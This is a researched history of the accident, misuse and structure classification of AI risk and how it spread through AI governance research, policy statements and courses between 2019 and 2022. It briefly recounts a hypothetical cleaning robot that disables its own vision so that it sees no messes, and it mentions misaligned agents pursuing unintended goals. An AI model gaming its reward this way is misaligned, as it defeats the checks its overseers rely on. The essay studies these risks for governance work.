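# How the split of AI risk into accident, misuse and structure entered policy writing, 2019 to 2022

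## What did "accident", "misuse" and "structure" mean when the split was proposed?

One of the best-known classifications of risk in AI governance research has three categories: accident, misuse and structure. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises because technology and incentives push even careful, well-meaning people towards bad outcomes.

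This three-way split comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for policy readers published that February in Lawfare, an American online publication on law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown University. Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Their argument draws far more on political science than on computer science.

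The article does not use "existential risk" or "misalignment", two terms common in related literature. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Colleagues at Dafoe's institute had written about both for years, so he and his co-author certainly knew the terms.

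### The pair before 2019

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, governments had in about a year adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, held dozens of hearings and announced billions of dollars in funding. Canada and France had launched an International Panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The US Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI, and the Pentagon had asked one of its advisory bodies for ethical principles. Many of these initiatives were meant to reduce risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that officials would work from analysts' existing list of risks, which had only two entries.

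Dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse was by then a "prevailing approach in the field", they wrote. They gave no figures, but earlier documents support the claim, at least for the small circle of funders and researchers who worried about powerful future systems. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2015 write-up for the project that became the foundation Open Philanthropy, warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". Its examples of misuse were turning AI into a weapon or a tool of social control. It classed misalignment as an accident, in which someone might create an extremely powerful agent whose values did not match humanity's.

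In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, defined misuse and accident risks more fully in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He used "misuse risks" to mean powerful technology in the hands of authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power. He used "accident risks" to mean that highly capable systems might pursue their assigned goals in harmful and unexpected ways, for instance because programmers had written down a different goal from the one they had in mind. He added a third class, "other risks", for changes that come from the widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that leaves many people with worse jobs or none. He tentatively expected to give this class less attention, because such harms would probably build up gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more effort from others.

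The following month, the machine learning paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems, and set out five research problems for preventing them. Its running example was an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster or, if rewarded for an environment free of messes, disable its own vision so that it would find none. The paper mentioned misuse in one line of a closing list of related problems, under the name "abuse". Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper as a treatment of accident risk and mentioned that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of his foundation.

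Misuse had its own reference work by February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies. Dafoe was one of them, a year before he and Zwetsloot called the division into accident and misuse too narrow.

Not everyone in this circle divided AI risk into accident and misuse. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, separated misalignment from what he called strategic risks, which come from the way governments and companies react to the prospect of very powerful AI. His strategic risks were arms races, misuse and accidents. He included accidents because a developer who spends money on safety has less to spend on racing. Karnofsky had made a similar remark about institutions that race to deploy AI. So the idea that competition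 makes accidents more likely was already circulating in 2019, and Dewey had come close to giving it its own category. Most people who used the accident and misuse categories treated competition as something that made those risks worse.

### The two familiar categories

Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept the categories of accident and misuse and defined them for readers new to the terms. Misuse covers any unethical use of AI, and malicious uses are only the clearest cases. Their examples included deepfakes, realistic but fabricated images, video or audio, which people could use for political disruption or automated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). They also mentioned the fear that drones better able to navigate and recognise targets by themselves could become a new kind of mobile improvised bomb. People who focus on misuse stress that AI is "dual-use",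 meaning that the same advance serves good and bad ends. They tend to discuss ways of keeping dangerous capabilities from the wrong people, such as reviewing research before publication.

In the article, accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The typical example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Such accidents become a greater concern as engineers build AI into vehicles and energy systems, and as learning systems become too complex for anyone to foresee how they will fail. Researchers try to reduce this risk by working on interpretability, which gives people some insight into what an algorithm is doing, and robustness, which keeps a system from failing catastrophically when it encounters errors or new circumstances.

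The Lawfare definition is broader than Karnofsky's and less alarming. It does not mention the goals of an AI system. The words "unintended ways" could easily cover misalignment, but a reader who knew only the Lawfare article would have thought of car crashes and power failures.

### The case for a structural perspective

They objected that a harm usually has a long chain of causes, while the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last one, either the system that went wrong or the person who abused it. Policymakers then write ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, but overlook chances to intervene earlier.

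The argument depends on what would have had to be different for the harm not to happen. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious individual with other motives or without access to the technology. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, changing one agent reduces the risk considerably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed instead that in many situations one agent could behave differently and the risk would stay about the same. Social scientists call the environment and incentives that produce this result "structure", in contrast to "agency", the choices of particular people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

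Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause it. The timetables interlocked, so mobilisation had to be fast and all-or-nothing, and a government that feared attack could not take a small precautionary step. Largely defensive decisions made under uncertainty then led to a general war. The railways ran as intended and nobody misused them, so neither accident nor misuse describes their contribution. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, and the example supports only the claim that a technology can do harm in this way.

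To apply the idea, they suggested asking whether a new technology blurs the line between attack and defence, whether its dangerous capabilities will spread easily, and whether it creates uncertainty or misunderstanding. They also suggested asking whether it creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes competition appear winner-take-all. They mostly called this a "structural perspective", a way of examining risks of any kind, and used the term "structural risks" only near the end. Later writers disagreed about whether structure is a category of risk or a perspective.

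### How AI changes structure

One half of the structural perspective concerns how AI changes the political, social and economic environment, and whether those changes could push capable, well-meaning leaders into dangerous or expensive decisions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the clearest work on structural risk concerned nuclear weapons. Deterrence rests on second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines that a state could still use to retaliate after an attack. AI might help a rival collect and process enough data to track those forces and perhaps destroy them. A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They added that it "remains to be seen" how plausible this scenario is.

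They saw a similar mechanism in cyber operations. States already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis, and many analysts expect AI to strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would increase that pressure. Outside security, they pointed to monopoly, where AI favours companies that are already big, to the replacement of workers by machines, and to the loss of privacy as personal data becomes easier to collect and sell.

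The economic examples overlap with the leftover class that Karnofsky had set aside in 2016. The nuclear example does not, and it gives a reason to rank the whole class higher. Karnofsky had ranked these harms lower because he expected them to be slow and less than catastrophic, but a nuclear exchange that began because two governments had lost confidence in their deterrents would be sudden and catastrophic. This reason depends on whether AI can expose submarines and mobile missiles well enough to cause such a loss of confidence, which the article leaves open.

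### How structure changes AI: the Uber crash

The perspective also considers the reverse, how existing pressures and institutions shape the way people build and use AI. These may be underlying causes of events that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. The article's main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

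As Zwetsloot and Dafoe told it, commentators first blamed the brittle vision systems of self-driving cars for the crash. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent it. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because an oversensitive one would make their car look bad next to competitors'. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that more or better engineers might have helped, but that career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

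The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry nine months after the article appeared, and its account is more complicated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

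The car then waited one second, because Uber had programmed a pause before any emergency braking so that the system could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take control. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

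So the commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right. The article's claim about braking is more accurate for a different system, Volvo's factory-installed emergency brake, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

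The evidence about motive is thinner than the article suggests. The story of the chief executive matches one that Business Insider published three months earlier, based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal documents. Managers were planning a demonstration ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive. In November 2017 a product document included a request for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end demonstration. Two days later engineers emailed that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers if the operator failed to take over in time. An employee told the reporters that gentler responses might also make for a smoother ride. On the Volvo brake, Uber and Volvo both told the NTSB that the two radar systems used the same frequencies and that the brakes could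 not rank competing commands. Pressure from above may well have influenced these decisions, but nobody has documented that it caused them.

Other evidence from the inquiry still supports the structural reading. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, a clear case of one agent at the end of a causal chain. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones. Research on automation consistently finds that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. With a different person in that seat but the same software and supervision,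 much of the danger would remain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this counterfactual in mind, and it fits the operator better than the engineers they wrote about.

The NTSB also faulted Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. Federal regulators had no safety standards for automated driving and only invited developers to submit safety reports. Sixteen had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued that countries usually deal with domestic structural pressure through legislatures, agencies and courts, and that the main obstacle is that regulators are short of money and competence.

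Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the Tempe crash "was not an accident", since anyone could have predicted it and people could have avoided it. The Lawfare definition doesn't require an accident to be unpredictable or unavoidable, only that the system behaved in a way that wasn't intended. That test is awkward to apply to the Tempe crash, because the mislabelling was unintended but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard.

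The problem is harder between states because no authority above them can impose a safety rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail but thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

### What the authors recommended

In one of the article's two closing proposals, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the people who work on AI policy. Those concerned with misuse were already borrowing from fields such as biotechnology, and those concerned with accidents relied on engineers. Neither group had much experience with the question that structure raises, which is how outcomes like war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone wanting them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that few social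 scientists other than economists were interested in AI yet, and they thought the newcomers would need technical colleagues to teach them what the systems can do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also urged more work on shared norms and institutions. A single company or country can reduce some risks alone (their example was accidental bias in an algorithm), but it cannot remove pressure from its competitors. Doing so requires a common definition of the problem, agreement on limits, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. They thought it best to begin while relations were fairly calm, and they took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and from the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They did not name a particular institution to build or rule to adopt, so the article gave officials a clearer idea of whom to involve than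 of what to propose.

### Three degrees of adoption

Later writers borrowed from this scheme to different extents. Full use means naming all three categories: accident, misuse and structure. Partial use means naming only accident and misuse. A document has the same shape if it sorts AI risks into three similar groups under other names. For example, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page about Open Philanthropy's priorities, lists "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects".

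Full use is the strongest evidence that a writer had read Zwetsloot and Dafoe, especially where the writer also adopts the word "structural" and the concern with incentives. The three-part split alone proves little, since Karnofsky had already listed misuse, accidents and a third class of social effects together in 2016. Partial use is the weakest evidence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their 2019 article to change the habit of dividing risk into only accident and misuse, and a writer could have found those two categories in almost anything the field had produced since 2015.

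## How did research centres take up the split?

The three-way split spread first among people who already worked together. When the Lawfare article appeared, Zwetsloot was a research affiliate at GovAI, Dafoe's centre in Oxford, which still lists Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article among its research papers. Zwetsloot was also a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank founded in 2019.

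### The people around the article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked Emefa Agawu, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung and Michael Page for their help, and the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI for institutional support. Brundage was the first author of the 2018 report on malicious use.

Most of this group had been talking for some time. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for GovAI, thanked Zwetsloot and all of the seven except Agawu and Askell. He also thanked Karnofsky, Dewey, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who between them had written much of the earlier material on accidents and misuse. He referred newcomers to a syllabus compiled by Zwetsloot for reading on near-term security problems.

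Some of the ideas spread by word of mouth. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone later tried to define "structural risk", taking many of their points from a talk by Zwetsloot. They thanked Garfinkel for a conversation and Dafoe for comments on a related piece. Talks and conversations are rarely cited, so citations probably understate how far the split spread within this group and are a better guide to its spread elsewhere.

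### GovAI's agenda of 2018

Dafoe finished the first full version of the agenda in August 2018, less than six months before the Lawfare article. He wrote it for researchers entering the field and limited it to extreme risks.

Dafoe divided the subject by type of research question. The "technical landscape" covered what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covered how governments, companies and publics compete over AI, and "ideal governance" covered what they would build if they could cooperate. He compared this to planning a city, which needs someone who knows the price and strength of steel, someone who understands what developers and residents want, and someone to draw the master plan.

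His list of catastrophic risks was divided differently again, mostly by kind of outcome. It had four entries: totalitarian rule that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values, and "value erosion", in which competitors repeatedly give up things they care about to keep up with each other. Each of these could have several causes. A dictator who uses AI to crush opponents is misusing it, for instance, but surveillance might also weaken democracies without anyone planning it.

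The three-way split does appear in a short passage in the part on AI safety. Dafoe wrote that most thinking about AI safety used the lens of "AI accident risks", meaning undesired outcomes from one particular, intentionally designed system. He contrasted this with a relatively neglected framing, "AI systemic risks", meaning undesired outcomes, some of them very traditional, that emerge from many agents competing and cooperating and that new forms of AI can amplify. His example was inadvertent nuclear war, which he thought could happen without an accident or misuse because AI might change the strategic situation faster than governments could develop the understanding, norms and institutions to cope with it. In the next paragraph he named three kinds of risk for safety researchers to reduce, "accident, misuse, and emergent risks".

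The article's main idea and its nuclear example were already in print in 2018. The article gave the idea a name and argued for it more fully, in a much shorter text that a busy official might read. It replaced "systemic" and "emergent" with "structural", which brought in the social scientist's contrast between structure and agency.

The agenda also goes further than the article in examining how structure affects accidents. Dafoe wanted researchers to estimate what he called the safety production function, the relation between what developers put in (money, talent, computing power, time for testing) and how safe the resulting system is. If making a system safer reduces its performance only slightly, and a small lead over rivals brings little advantage, the problem is probably manageable. If safety reduces performance a lot and a small lead brings a large advantage, developers will be under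 pressure to skimp on safety, and governments may need drastic new institutions.

Dafoe set out a range of opinion on how hard the technical problem is. On an "easy" view, modest effort, perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the cost of developing a system, would reliably prevent catastrophe. On a "hard" view, safety would cost more than the rest of development. People in between think nearly everything depends on incentives. Some of them think companies already have good reason to build safe systems, as bridge builders do. Others expect a few accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation that correct the incentives, and still others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has so far with nuclear weapons. The pessimists in this group think profit, rivalry and overconfidence will leave developers without the patience they need. Dafoe noted in a footnote that people who hope to learn from accidents are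 assuming that survivable ones will come first.

### Three views of AI

In September 2020 Dafoe returned to the split in an essay on why people should work on AI governance. He wrote it mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity fares over the very long run. Unlike the Lawfare article, the essay focused on existential risk, and Dafoe used the idea of structure to argue that his readers were considering too few sources of that risk.

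Dafoe described three perspectives on what advanced AI will be. Many longtermists begin with what he called the superintelligence perspective, in which advanced AI is an agent far more capable than any human. Its best-known statements include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The main worries are whether people can control such an agent, whether developers will cut corners in a race to build it, and who will govern it afterwards. He thought this perspective most useful for scenarios in which AI improves very quickly, for example by improving itself.

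The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a large and varied population of AI systems worldwide. Some might behave like agents, while others would be more like services or corporations. Dafoe's examples came from Eric Drexler, who expected many narrow but superhuman services, and Robin Hanson, who imagined machine workers gradually pushing humans out of the economy.

The third perspective treats AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly ordinary AI could lower workers' share of income, make repression easier, concentrate markets or undermine nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts came closest to this view. He didn't ask readers to choose between the perspectives, since even someone who fears superintelligence most will want to know what sort of world it would arrive in.

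Dafoe wrote that most people who hold the superintelligence perspective think of risk mainly as misuse and accidents, where one person or group could have prevented the harm. The ecology perspective, and especially the general purpose technology perspective, makes structural risks easier to see.

His illustration was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It would be hard to find one person or company whose malice or negligence brought these about, or a last moment when somebody could have stepped in. The effects of such a technology are spread out, slow and uncertain, and the people affected can't easily make contracts about them. This is a better example than the railways of 1914 in one respect, because hardly anyone disputes that engines burning fossil fuel helped to warm the climate. But it is much broader. Blitzkrieg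 was a deliberate use of engines to attack other countries, and its victims could have named someone to blame. Structure explains only why, in that case, armies everywhere had to respond to the engine once it existed.

### A changed definition of accident

Dafoe's 2020 essay defined misuse in almost the same words as in 2019 but changed the definition of accident. The earlier definition was harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways, and the new one was unintended harm that the system's developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented.

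The 2019 definition of an accident is about the machine's behaviour, while the 2020 definition is about what its makers could have known and done, so the two can classify the same case differently. The Tempe crash fits the 2019 definition awkwardly but is plainly an accident under the 2020 one, since nobody wanted to hurt Elaine Herzberg and Uber could have foreseen the danger. If a system fails in a way that no developer could have anticipated, the 2019 definition covers the failure but the 2020 definition doesn't. Such a failure may not count as structural either, since it needn't involve competition or incentives.

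Dafoe gave no reason for the change, but it makes the contrast with structure neater, because accident and misuse now both involve somebody who could have prevented the harm. It also leaves out harms that are unforeseeable but not structural, though how many depends on how broadly one reads "in principle".

### How structure could lead to catastrophe

Dafoe argued that structural risks could lead to existential catastrophe directly, or could act as existential risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely without causing it themselves. This was his answer to longtermists who might have granted all this and still regarded structural risks as a lesser problem, as Karnofsky had regarded the social effects of AI in 2016. He compared risk factors to smoking, since a policy that gets people to smoke less may do more against cancer than spending on chemotherapy.

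He then listed some pathways. Better sensors and cyberweapons could make nuclear war more likely. Rapid shifts in power between countries could break the bargains that keep the peace. Automation, surveillance and global markets dominated by a few firms could produce a very unequal and undemocratic world or, at the extreme, a lasting totalitarian one. Social media may already have made democracies worse at deliberating, which would matter if they had to make decisions about advanced AI. He didn't put a probability on any of these. Several are familiar worries about politics, and he wrote little about how a badly governed world would lead to a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

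The last pathway was a race, in which developers who compete hard will give up some safety for performance. Dafoe extended this to any value that gets in the way of winning. He feared that, over a long period, competition could favour countries, companies or AI systems that have given up most of what people care about. He had called this value erosion in his 2018 agenda.

One reader disputed the argument in a comment, pointing out that competition often rewards safety. Parents pay more for safe baby products, and carmakers advertise how well their cars protect passengers. Where firms do neglect safety, customers may not want to pay for it. The reader cited Ford, where only 2 percent of buyers once took a $27 seat belt option. On this view, competition makes AI dangerous for the narrower reason that an unsafe system also harms people who neither built nor bought it.

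Dafoe accepted part of this. Where safety helps a firm win, he replied, competition will supply it, and his argument concerned the safety that competition doesn't supply. But he denied that harm to outsiders was necessary. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize, so people spend heavily on prizes they mostly don't win, and they spend more as the prize becomes more valuable. Similarly, a developer could rationally accept more danger to itself to stay in a contest. The pressure depends on how much extra effort improves the chance of winning, so it is slight when one side is far ahead and greatest when rivals are level.

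The exchange makes the claim about races narrower and easier to defend. Competition reduces the kinds of safety that don't help anyone win, and it does the most damage where outsiders bear the risk. The Tempe crash roughly fits this pattern, since a smooth ride might have impressed Uber's chief executive while a pedestrian bore the danger.

### From argument to field-building

Dafoe argued that whom to fund and hire depends on which risks one expects. Someone convinced of the superintelligence perspective should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build such a system and help them do it well. Someone who expects structural risks must consider many more scenarios and institutions, and so needs economists, lawyers, historians and experts on war as well as engineers. He wanted a "metropolis" connected to all these communities rather than an isolated island.

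This extended the Lawfare article's call for social scientists, and he supported it with an estimate that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written results. Research also trains people, gives them standing and puts them in touch with decision-makers. His example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. He argued that no plan written years earlier could have anticipated the personalities and quarrels involved, but that it mattered a great deal which experts took part. The 80 percent was his own guess, and he directed a centre that trained such people.

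Commenters on Dafoe's essay disagreed about whether such a wide range of work was a single field. One doubted that a crash programme to build superintelligence and the gradual growth of inequality required the same expertise. A defender of the essay answered that it was too early to specialise because nobody yet knew which problems mattered most. The first commenter accepted this as a reason not to specialise yet, but still saw no positive definition that covered all the work. Another commenter, from Cambridge, thought researchers at the university's two centres concerned with existential risk and the future of AI would agree with much of Dafoe's framing.

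### Shah's judgement

Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote a widely read weekly newsletter on AI alignment, summarised the essay within weeks. He presented it as a challenge to people who picture one very powerful AI agent. He wrote that such people think of accident, in which the agent "wants" to harm us, and misuse, in which a bad actor uses it to do so. This description of accident is much more specific than Dafoe's definition, which doesn't mention what the system "wants".

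Shah paired the essay with an interview in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that interactions among many AI systems and many people are a neglected extinction risk. Shah then tried to decide how someone trained in computer science should choose between working on these interactions and working on intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants.

He had earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment at 10 percent, assuming that longtermists did nothing about it, and had heard other estimates from under 1 percent to 80 percent. He was inclined to consider the structural and extinction risks in the two pieces about as important as failed intent alignment. He thought they were also more neglected, since longtermists and their allies were putting perhaps ten to a hundred times as much effort into intent alignment.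 But he expected a given amount of work to achieve more on alignment. He considered alignment a hard and still poorly defined problem, but a single technical one. Structural risks were more uncertain, and progress on them would require many kinds of expertise. He was quite unsure what to advise technical people, but preferred that generalists work on AI governance.

Shah disagreed with Critch on one point that also matters for Dafoe. Critch thought interactions among many systems were by far the more likely way for humanity to go extinct. Shah was less persuaded, because governments, regulators and national security agencies already exist to deal with dangers of this kind. When a critic brought up climate change, which those institutions were failing to deal with, Shah agreed that it counted against his view, but less than the critic thought. Dafoe had also listed climate change among the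 harms from the combustion engine.

Five years later, Shah used the idea of structural risk again in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that places structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. An online summary, *Risk Areas*, describes structural risks as harms from "multi-agent dynamics, where no single agent is at fault" and names incentives and culture as their drivers. Both the term and the emphasis on incentives closely match the Lawfare article.

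### A thin literature

Shah's estimate of neglect concerned effort, and others noticed a similar imbalance in what people wrote. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* diagrammed the contested assumptions behind arguments about AI safety. One reader complained in a comment that it dealt with accidents and should have made this clearer. It seemed to the reader that, at least on existential risk, much less had been written about misuse and structural risk than about accidents, and that a decent summary of the misuse and structural literature might take only a day or so.

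The reader blamed this partly on habit. People wrote about "AI x-risk" (existential risk from AI) but discussed only accidents, so their readers never heard of the other categories or assumed they were minor. This was an impression, and the reader hadn't counted anything. Still, a later forum post, *What we're missing*, made the same complaint, though by then misalignment and misuse were getting most of the attention. People had adopted the word "structural" but had produced little research under that label.

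### Belfield's talk and table

By early 2022 the split could be presented as common knowledge, at least in Cambridge. That February Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave a talk on how AI governance could go wrong to the local effective altruism group (effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good and then do it). He said that risk is "generally split" into accident, misuse and structure, and credited the division to Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

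Belfield filled in the categories with a small table that gave a work or an example for each, in the near term and the long term.

| | Accident | Misuse | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | Amodei and colleagues on accidents | Brundage and colleagues on malicious use | A flash crash that becomes a "flash war" |
| Long term | Russell's *Human Compatible* | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |

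Belfield illustrated near-term structural risk first with the stock market crash of May 2010, when prices plunged within minutes and then recovered. He blamed the interaction of many automated trading programs, but said that nobody is entirely sure what happened. He then borrowed a scenario from Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, in which two automated defence systems on the border between North and South Korea might react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene, and start a war. In the long term, competition between powerful systems could cause a conflict or waste resources that humanity might have used better.

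In 2018, Dafoe had used the same stock market crash as an example of a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce from time to time however carefully people run them. But two pages later he defined accident risk as harm from one particular system, and under that definition a crash caused by many interacting programs would be systemic. Because it's unclear whether an accident can involve several systems, two people who both accepted the scheme could classify the same event differently.

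The table also supports the complaint that the literature was thin. Belfield listed a whole book for long-term accident risk. For long-term misuse he listed Bostrom's book, but said he thought nobody had yet written the definitive one. For long-term structural risk he listed the short Lawfare article that had introduced the category three years earlier.

Belfield added a second distinction, between racing and dominance, that cut across the three categories. Rivals who race may neglect safety, but a company or state with no rivals can also be careless, and would make decisions for everybody without their consent. He thought the field had paid more attention to racing. His remedies for racing were cooperation between companies and arms control between states, and his remedies for dominance were competition law and international constraints. Arms control and competition law both change the situation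 in which companies and states act, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked policymakers to think about.

Belfield was speaking to an effective altruism group and belonged to the same small circle of researchers as Dafoe, so his "generally" describes that circle best. Courses were already teaching the split to newcomers, but Dafoe himself sorted risks differently in a 2022 handbook chapter.

### OpenAI's wording

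In February 2023, a year after Belfield's talk, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of how it meant to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), its name for AI systems generally smarter than humans. The statement warns of a "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Misuse and accidents are also categories in the Lawfare article, and societal disruption takes the place of that article's third category, structure.

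OpenAI's three risks may be connected to the 2019 split. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked OpenAI for its support that year. OpenAI's statement also mentioned the danger of accelerating an unsafe race, and presented the company's cap on shareholders' returns as protection against the incentive to capture value without limit. Both points concern structure. But OpenAI named no source for its three risks, and one of them, societal disruption, is a kind of harm rather than a cause of harm, which is what structure meant in 2019. Mass unemployment would be a societal disruption whether it came from competition among careful employers or from one reckless government.

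The wording of OpenAI's statement is closer to the list on Open Philanthropy's undated page, which ends with "harmful societal effects". OpenAI's staff might have taken the list from there, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, or from conversations with either group, or they might have had no particular source. Without a citation, the similarity doesn't prove where the list came from, so the statement counts only as an example of a similar split.

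## How was the split taught to newcomers?

The earliest dated classroom use of the split seems to be a worksheet from November 2019, nine months after the Lawfare article. Jeffrey Ding, a GovAI researcher, wrote it for doctoral students at Oxford. He cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe, divided AI risks into accident, misuse and structure, and explained each with examples from cyber operations.

In Ding's accident example, an automated defence system malfunctions. In his misuse example, a hacker uses AI to automate spearphishing, which is phishing with messages tailored to a particular victim. In his structural example, nobody has done anything yet, but AI favours attack over defence, which gives governments more reason to break into one another's networks early. The Lawfare article had made the same point about cyber operations.

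The three causes are easier to compare when their examples come from one field. The article took its main accident example from self-driving cars and its main structural example from nuclear weapons, so a hurried reader could have concluded that the categories were about different technologies.

The examples also overlap. If AI favours attack over defence, hackers will succeed more often, so Ding's structural example is one of the causes of his misuse example. A company that expects more attacks may also release a defence system before testing it properly, and then the malfunction has a structural cause too. The structural perspective of 2019 would lead a student to look for these connections in every case, whereas a division into three kinds of risk encourages the student to put each case under only one. Ding taught the division, so structure had become a category of risk in at least one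 classroom within a year.

He then asked his students to build an alternative. They could have sorted risks by who gets hurt, by how quickly the harm arrives or, as Dafoe had in his 2018 agenda, mostly by kind of outcome. Sorting by speed would separate a sudden war from a slow loss of jobs, although both can be structural risks. A student who tried this would have learned that the split is one choice among several and seen what it leaves out. The worksheet is good evidence that one group of students encountered the scheme and had to think about it, but it doesn't show whether they went on using it.

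### Reading lists

For the next two years AI governance had no standard textbook or online course. Newcomers depended on reading lists that researchers and student groups shared and borrowed from. Markus Anderljung of GovAI compiled one for Oxford in spring 2020, with two or three readings on each of nine topics. It isn't clear whether the list included the Lawfare article.

Oxford's effective altruism group worked through Anderljung's list, one topic a week. Members read for about two hours, wrote notes in a shared document and discussed them on an hour-long call. Five people came nearly every week, and about ten came at least once. The organiser recruited them from people who had already finished one of the group's longer courses. One member decided against a career in AI governance, which the organiser counted as a success. Organisers of such groups cared about careers and had little reason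 to check whether members now divided risks into accident, misuse and structure.

Dafoe's essay on AI governance, which explains the split to longtermists, came out that September and soon appeared regularly on new reading lists. Mauricio Baker made two lists in 2021, one of them for a summer programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Another syllabus from around then, assembled from several older lists, opened with Dafoe's essay and nine pages of his 2018 agenda but left out the Lawfare article. Its unit on China has optional readings under the heading "structural", which cover how digital networks and economic interdependence give some countries power over others. This is an ordinary use of the word in international relations, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed a different one.

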